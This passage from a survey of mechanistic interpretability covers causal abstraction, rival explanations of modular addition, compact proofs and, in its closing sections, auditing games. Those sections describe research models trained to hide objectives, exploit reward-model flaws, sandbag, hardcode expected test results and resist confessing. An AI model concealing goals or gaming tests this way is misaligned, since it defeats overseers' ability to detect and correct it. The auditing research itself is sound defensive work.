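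Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one variable, which records the order of the names. They compared it with Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models had learned the task, but with a nonlinear mapping, the algorithm matched models of every size. The match was perfect even for models with random weights, so this method would fail the same control that automatic labels failed.

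The linear mapping was more discriminating. In the largest model, its accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training. Sutter and colleagues say this makes them lean towards linear mappings for this task, but they can't formally justify the preference. They advise using a linear mapping if an investigator has reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, the investigator has to trade the mapping's accuracy against its complexity, much as with probes.

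Philosophers have faced a similar problem since the 1980s, when Hilary Putnam argued that on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects count as running almost any program. Thomas Icard and his co-authors connect the two problems in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They accept that even a very complicated mapping shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because we can use the mapping to control the network's output. But they deny that every such mapping explains the network. We usually want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training, and they argue that this requires restricting the mapping to something close to how the system itself works.

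Their example is a child who can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether these two judgements agree. If the child has learned a general method, the method should also work for a pair of arrows. Sutter and colleagues similarly trained the nonlinear mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. Accuracy was low, so the mapping had not found a general representation of name order.

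This reply leaves open exactly which mappings to allow. Icard and his co-authors expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and task. Linear mappings are a reasonable default for language models, but researchers have found that a small recurrent network trained to repeat sequences stores them in a clearly nonlinear way, which a linear mapping would miss.

### The clock and the pizza

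Rival explanations also arise without anyone contriving them. The small transformer in the previous section added numbers by treating them as angles on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. A network with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, but another, whose attention was fixed to weight all positions equally, learned a different one, which they call the pizza algorithm.

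Both networks place the numbers on circles. The clock algorithm multiplies sines and cosines to add the two angles, while the pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3 and 10 + 6 both give 4 o'clock. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies towards 8 o'clock. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on that line, so the network only needs to identify the line. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

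The network needs absolute values to treat opposite ends of a line alike. Relu units can compute them, since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). The rival network at the start of this section works the same way.

For one circle, with w defined as before, the two algorithms give each possible answer c these scores:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This distance is 0 for numbers opposite each other on the clock face, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, so the pizza algorithm can't find their sums from this circle. With several circles of different frequencies, numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

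The formulas therefore predict different scores even when both networks give the right answer:

| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of the correct answer's score from a − b (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of the gradients for the two inputs (%) | 33 | 99 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept (%) | 100 | 91.4 |

Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention and compared its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Someone who tested only the clock formula might have thought it fit fairly well.

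They then trained many networks with attention between the two extremes and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as the attention became less fixed. Some networks appeared to mix the two. Many used neither, and only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings.

Later work disputes whether these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of units instead of single ones, across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that networks with fixed and trainable attention implement the same algorithm, with geometrically equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also describes both types of network with one scheme. In this scheme, each group of units responds to roughly evenly spaced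 numbers, and several groups with different spacings together pick out the answer.

Part of this disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm includes. The networks Zhong and colleagues measured do score their answers differently. That difference matters for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong, but not for describing what all such networks have in common.

The clock and the pizza describe different networks, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, that proposed inconsistent but apparently valid explanations of how the same model performed an algorithmic task.

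### Choosing between explanations that fit

One response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that are based on different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If an investigator only wants to predict or control a model's output, two explanations that are equally useful for this may both be acceptable. This is less satisfactory if the explanations differ on something the investigator cares about, such as whether a part of the model will matter on other inputs.

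Another response is to add criteria, most obviously simplicity. But Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity was enough to single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more part.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a longer list from the philosophy of science. They call its items explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The list includes:

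| Virtue | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation fits the observations used to build it |
| Simplicity | It has few parts, a short description, or a short program that generates it |
| Falsifiability | It makes predictions that could turn out wrong |
| Being hard to vary | No small edit gives a better balance of accuracy and complexity |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts observations made later |
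| Unification | It connects observations that would otherwise seem separate |
| Lawfulness | It draws on general principles about neural networks |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between rivals. The last of these has a formula:

value = log(probability of the observations if the explanation is true) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if every nearby alternative has a lower value. This criterion is meant to penalise explanations that someone can patch whenever a prediction fails.

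The choice of simplicity measure also matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite work on sparse autoencoders in which minimising description length, instead of the number of active features, made the explanation unique and avoided unwanted feature splitting. But they acknowledge that the field has not agreed on a measure, so two investigators could rank the same explanations differently. They also find that circuit research does poorly on unification and lawfulness because it usually treats each circuit separately.

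They consider the compact proof the most promising candidate for a combined test. It uses an explanation to prove that the model's accuracy is at least a certain value. For the 113-number transformer in the previous section, an investigator could calculate the exact accuracy by running all 12,769 pairs, without understanding how the model works. A good explanation should give a guarantee almost as strong with much less calculation. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

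In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi go beyond matching outputs and require the steps of an explanation to match the model's activations layer by layer. They also hold that the ideal explanation is unique. On the four inputs of the example network, the counting algorithm fits this standard better because its variables equal h1 and h2 exactly, while the logical algorithm has a 1 where h1 is 2. The standard doesn't determine which name to use, because "exactly one input is on" and "the sum is odd" describe the same activations.

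For that, we have to demand predictions on new inputs:

| Inputs | "The inputs differ" | "The sum is odd" | Example network | Rival network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

"The sum is odd" correctly predicts the example network's output twice and then fails. "The inputs differ" correctly predicts when the rival's output is above 0, but not how large it is. "Exactly one input is on" makes no clear prediction for 0.5 until someone defines "on", and they could choose a definition that fits the result after seeing it.

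Prediction is the most useful of these responses for someone without the training history, because they can test new predictions on the finished model. The investigator should find an input or an intervention on which the rival explanations disagree, as we did earlier for two explanations of h2, and write down what each predicts before running the model. This can rule out some rivals, but it can't prove that none are left.

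### Networks whose mechanism is known in advance

Researchers can also test a method on networks whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed to describe what transformers can compute. If a method yields a different mechanism from the program's, the method is wrong. However, compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method might succeed on them and fail on an ordinary model. InterpBench, from 2024, narrows this gap with transformers trained by gradient descent. The training requires that swapping a part's activations between inputs affect the output as swapping the matching program variable would.

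In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used known mechanisms to check a method that compares two models without explaining either. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Using a technique from the InterpBench researchers, they produced 100 networks for each program, all at least 96 per cent accurate.

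Their method makes an altered copy of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. It then checks whether each model's activations resemble those of its own copy more than those of the other model, where resemblance means that a linear transformation can turn one set into the other. After n rounds with two comparisons each,

score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where s is the number of comparisons in which the model's own copy was closer. If two models work the same way, each comparison should be like a coin toss. In ten rounds, s would then be about 10, giving a score of about 1. If the model's own copy is closer every time, s is 20 and the score is 0.

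Networks built from the same program scored high. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 against one another on average, while sorting programs scored 0.01 against counting programs. The method therefore found the main division between the programs without being given a description of them.

Sun and Toneva then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models completing sentences such as the one about Juana and Kristi. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the families use different circuits. This result is weaker evidence than the RASP test, though, because the "right answer" came from other researchers' explanations. To make the altered copies, Sun and Toneva also had to know which parts lie outside the circuit, and the circuit may not be unique.

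Benchmarks on ordinary language models have the same problem. MIB, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests how well methods find circuits and how well they locate the variables of a proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search did best at locating variables, while sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's own units. But nobody knows the true mechanisms of most models in MIB, so the benchmark mainly scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. Two incompatible circuits that reproduce the behaviour equally well would get the same score.

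## What an explanation lets one conclude about behaviour

Investigators usually want to explain a model so that they can make claims about its behaviour. These claims range from a report of tests already run to a statement about every possible input, and the evidence needed depends on the claim. In the table, the unit square means all pairs of inputs between 0 and 1.

| Claim about a model | Claim about the example network | Evidence needed |
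|---|---|---|
| What it did on tested inputs | It gave 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four on/off inputs | A record of the runs |
| What it will do on similar inputs | Its output will be between 0 and 1 on nearly all inputs drawn at random from the unit square | A large random sample of such inputs |
| What it will do on new kinds of input | It will give −1 on (3, 0) | An explanation that still holds for those inputs |
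| What it will never do | Its output is never above 1 on the unit square | A proof that covers every input in the stated set |

Testing alone can support claims about the tested inputs and similar ones. An explanation becomes useful when a claim covers new inputs that nobody has a sample of, or too many inputs to test.

An explanation that fits familiar inputs can still be wrong about new ones. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training text mentions no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One of the model's units makes it choose masculine words in Spanish. The unit could stand for "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from profession, or for "male", in which case it doesn't. Both readings fit the training text, so the investigator has to test the model on sentences unlike those it was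 trained on.

### Forecasting which rule a model will follow

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether one can predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from its internal activity on familiar ones in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses is valid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the equal-count rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing as opening parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from the left.

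| String | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Valid | Valid | Yes |
| `()))` | Invalid | Invalid | Yes |
| `())(` | Valid | Invalid | No |

Every model was at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings, so Li and colleagues could not tell from accuracy which rule each had learned. They then tested the models on 1,000 strings for which the rules give different answers. On these, 66 models always followed the equal-count rule and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 per cent of the time. Another 18 classified a string as valid whenever it began with an opening parenthesis, a rule that would have failed on the familiar strings.

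The forecast relies on what attention heads do at the end of a familiar string. Some heads attend mostly to the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones, or mostly to the other positions. If a model had a head that did this on at least 80 per cent of the relevant strings, Li and colleagues predicted that the model would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head followed the rule on most unfamiliar strings. The test missed about a third of the models that followed the rule.

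Training settings were sometimes a better guide than the attention test. When Li and colleagues split the models at random, the attention test ranked a nesting model above another model in 85 per cent of pairs. A forecast based on the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay (a training setting that keeps weights small) did so in 95 per cent. But when they tested models with a combination of settings that had not been used to fit the forecast, its score fell to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, while the attention test reached 73 per cent. Someone with only the finished model could count the layers and heads but would not know the weight decay.

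A head can be a sign that a model follows the nesting rule and still make the model follow it less often. To test whether the models relied on these heads, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. Models whose heads had picked out the offending positions on unfamiliar strings followed the rule less often after this change, as one would expect, but those whose heads had attended to the other positions followed it more often. Li and colleagues suggest that heads of the second kind are a side effect of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

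The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). So if disabling a part makes no difference on familiar inputs, that is weak evidence that the part won't matter on unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Attention to the sentence's main auxiliary verb again helped predict which rule a model would follow, but flattening that attention changed almost nothing. A pattern that predicts a behaviour can therefore help produce it, hinder it or have no effect on it.

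To establish these correlations, Li and colleagues needed many models whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs they already knew. An investigator with only one model would have to train a similar collection or assume that the correlations also hold for that model.

### Predicting when one model will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, needed only one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. They wanted to predict which of its answers would be correct after a change to the prompts, such as new wording. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that earlier research had matched to the model:

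1. Use distributed alignment search to find the directions that carry one of the algorithm's variables.
2. Run the model on the new input and record the activations along those directions.
3. Insert them into runs on several other inputs that the model answers correctly.
4. Check how often the output changes as the algorithm requires. The more often it does, the more likely the model's answer to the new input is to be correct.

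In the task with sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. If the model answers a new sentence with the first name, inserting the variable's value from that sentence into the model's processing of another sentence should make it give the other sentence's first name. If this usually fails, the model probably reached its original answer in some other way, and the method predicts that the answer is wrong.

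The table compares this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe on the last token of the prompt. The figures are the percentage of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, that a method ranked correctly, so guessing would give 50.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price in a given range? Different currency format | 96, 91 | 63 | 63 | 86 |
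| Which name comes next? Different language | 98, 83 | 77 | 61 | 99.7 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 65, 55 | 77 | 69 | 81 |

Counterfactual simulation was best for eight of the ten changes tested and improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on familiar inputs, and confidence did slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions (81 against 79). Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the questions cover many subjects and share little besides their format, so researchers know only a small part of the mechanism.

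Some activations in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

Huang and colleagues found that the parts the model uses were the best predictors, whereas Li and colleagues did not. The results are compatible because the two groups were predicting different things. Li and colleagues wanted to know which of many models had learned a certain rule, which a by-product of learning can indicate. Huang and colleagues had to examine the mechanism itself because they were testing whether one model was using a known mechanism on a particular input. Their approach suits an investigator with one finished model, provided that someone has already worked out how the model does the task.

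Nobody has done so for olympiad mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition on this subject. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change, such as different side lengths for a triangle. They must predict whether the model will also solve the altered versions. The organisers planned to use 180 problems, half previously unpublished, and at least eight of the strongest models from an earlier contest.

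Before the competition, two simple methods were tested on one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the last token of the problem was right 58 per cent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Neither method uses an explanation of how the model solves problems, so an entry that does use one would have to beat 69 per cent to show that the explanation helps.

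### A bound that holds for every input

We can prove from the example network's weights that its output stays between 0 and 1 everywhere on the unit square. Let s = x1 + x2, which lies between 0 and 2.

If s is at most 1, then h1 = s and h2 = 0, so output = s.

If s is greater than 1, then h1 = s and h2 = s − 1, so the output is s − 2·(s − 1) = 2 − s.

In both cases the output is between 0 and 1, which completes the proof. The proof covers infinitely many inputs in two lines because we know that both units depend on the same sum. Without knowing this, we could still bound each unit separately. Since h1 is between 0 and 2 and h2 is between 0 and 1, the output is between 0 − 2·1 = −2 and 2 − 2·0 = 2. These bounds are correct but much less useful, because they allow for h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, a combination that no input produces.

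Suppose that we instead test 3,000 inputs drawn at random from the unit square, and the output is always between 0 and 1. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, we would see 3,000 clean tests only about 5 per cent of the time:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, but only for inputs drawn in the same way. To see why this matters, add a third unit to the network:

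h3 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1.98)

output = h1 − 2·h2 + 100·h3

The new unit does nothing until the sum passes 1.98. The output then climbs steeply and reaches 2 at (1, 1). It exceeds 1 on only about 0.005 per cent of the unit square, so 3,000 random tests would find no failures 86 per cent of the time. It would be correct to conclude that failures are rarer than 0.1 per cent. But if someone used the network only with inputs of 0 and 1, with all four combinations equally common, it would fail a quarter of the time.

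The weights reveal the problem immediately. The output changes in a straight line between the sums at which a unit switches on, so its highest and lowest values must occur at one of those sums or at the ends of the range. We need to check only four sums:

| Sum of inputs | 0 | 1 | 1.98 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the altered network | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 2 |

A proof covers only the inputs and the property it states. The bound for the original network does not apply to (3, 0), where the output is −1. It also does not show that the output is correct, since the network still gives 1 for (0.5, 0.5).

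### How the cost of a proof grows

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did something similar for 151 small transformers. Each has one attention head and no MLP, and outputs the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can check all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and Gross and colleagues wanted to know how much of this checking an explanation could save.

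The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. The head copies reliably for all but roughly the seven smallest numbers. Those rarely matter, because one of them can be the largest only when all four numbers in the input are that small.

To turn this into a proof, they assume the worst about everything that the explanation leaves out. A program calculates the lowest accuracy that the model could then have, and a general argument shows that the true accuracy cannot be lower. The more the proof relies on the explanation, the fewer calculations it needs:

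| What the proof uses | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.92 |
| The division of the model into separate paths | 34 million | 95.31 |
| The explanation of what the head attends to and copies | 2 million | 70.2 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9 |

The guaranteed accuracies are averages over the 151 models. The proof with 34 million calculations saves work because a head's output is a weighted average of what it copies. If the model is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of those lists, so the program can skip the mixtures.

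The differences in computation grow quickly with the size of the task. Going from four numbers to five would multiply the computation by about 80 for the exhaustive check, but only by about 1.6 for the proof based on separate paths. Doubling the range of numbers would multiply it by 32 for the exhaustive check, by 8 for the proof based on separate paths and by about 4 for the proofs that need the least computation.

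The guarantee weakens for the same reason that bounding h1 and h2 separately gave a range of −2 to 2. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately allows for combinations that never occur. The last two rows of the table differ only in how they handle this problem. The better version separates out whatever two parts have in common before taking the worst case.

Small errors can also build up. Gross and colleagues approximated the table of attention scores by its single strongest pattern, with little error. But when they approximated each of the matrices that make up the table and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, the problem should get worse in models with many layers.

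One can also use proofs like these to grade explanations, which is the use Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour. When a single pattern described a model's attention scores better, a proof of the same length could guarantee higher accuracy.

With a guarantee of 95.31 per cent, the model could still fail on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the guarantee does not identify which ones. The method also requires a formal definition of success. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable definition of "does not deceive the user".

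### Searching for a hidden objective

Investigators can search for bad behaviour even when no one can write down the property to prove. Researchers test such searches with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find the flaw. These deliberately flawed models are called model organisms.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran one of these games, in which four teams of people investigated a model that exploited flaws in reward models and concealed this (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The available tools included sparse autoencoders. In another 2025 game, the outputs alone were not enough to identify models trained to do worse than they could. Both results suggest that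 looking inside a model can help, but there were too few teams to measure how much, and people can't repeat a game once they know the answer.

*AuditBench* replaces the people with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh each time. The benchmark consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to disclose it. After each investigation, the agent makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right.

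| Tools available to the agent | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5 |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0 |
| Chat, and a helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2 |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes the start of the target's replies | 51.6 |
| Chat, and activations altered to make the target more honest | 22.3 |

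The three best tools did not use the model's activations, although they required more control over the prompt than a chat service may allow. The tools that read or changed activations helped with only some of the models. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. For models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confessing, the rate was about 34 per cent with or without the tools. When the training also penalised examples of confessions, the tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

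An agent can miss the right answer even when its tool finds the right evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The altered activations did worse, because they made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

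In the most favourable cases, internal tools helped the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, a great deal. With ordinary chat, it discovered one document-trained model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 attempts with sparse autoencoder features and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that work through prompts. These figures partly depend on the agent's ability, since a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence.

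### How the test model was made

Success in an auditing game may depend on how the researchers made the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

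The models still differed widely in how easily interpretability tools could find the quirk, and no training method consistently produced the easiest or hardest models across quirks. However, the most realistic method tended to produce difficult ones. It altered some of the data in the model's original preference training, the stage in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, rather than adding the quirk to a finished model. Activation oracles identified the quirk about 41 per cent of the time for trained models overall, but only about 11 per cent of the time for models trained this way.

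Szablewski and colleagues trained another 96 models on the outputs of models with a quirk. Activation oracles found the quirk in about 16 per cent of attempts. The rate may be low because the original training texts have an unnatural style that leaves its own traces, while the new models were trained only on their teachers' ordinary-looking answers.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data had weakened the traces of narrow fine-tuning in activation differences, but it worked less reliably against activation oracles. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder for the oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about as easy in four. Most of the best results came from comparing the model with its base model, which an outside investigator may not have.

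The training method can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two of the cake-baking models that each showed their quirk 71 per cent of the time, one of which chatted normally while the other repeated itself. The logit lens, which uses the unembedding matrix to convert activations in the middle of a model into tokens, produced words related to the quirk more often in the model that chatted normally.

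The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76 across 19 of the models). Wang and colleagues also tested 80 models from another collection, whose makers had trained them to answer only "yes" or "no". One of these gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, which made it harder to audit by asking questions. An unrealistic model can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, or better, as the unnatural texts may have done.

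The three quirks are harmless, and the models in *The Model Organism Lottery* have only about a billion parameters, so nobody knows how well the tools would find a dangerous objective that arose by itself in a much larger model.

### When a search finds nothing

How reassuring a clean audit is depends on how often the audit would have found a problem. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds 58 per cent of hidden objectives, the best overall rate in *AuditBench*, then after a clean result the probability of a hidden objective is

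0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 0.045

The audit has reduced the probability from 10 to 4.5 per cent. For the hardest models in the benchmark, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent. At that rate, a clean result would reduce the probability only from 10 to 8 per cent.

Even these figures are optimistic. Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, and the agent always makes ten guesses, so the benchmark does not measure whether an auditor can recognise a model without one. The calculation also assumes that the real model is as easy to audit as the test models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that nobody knows which kind of test model best matches future systems, and recommend testing tools on many kinds.

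If a search finds no unwanted behaviour in a model, an investigator can test how much that result means by planting a known behaviour in a copy of the model, in several different ways, and checking how often the same search finds it. This test would not show whether the search can find behaviours unlike the planted ones. Better tools could find more of them, but cryptographic results limit what any efficient inspection of a model's weights can rule out.
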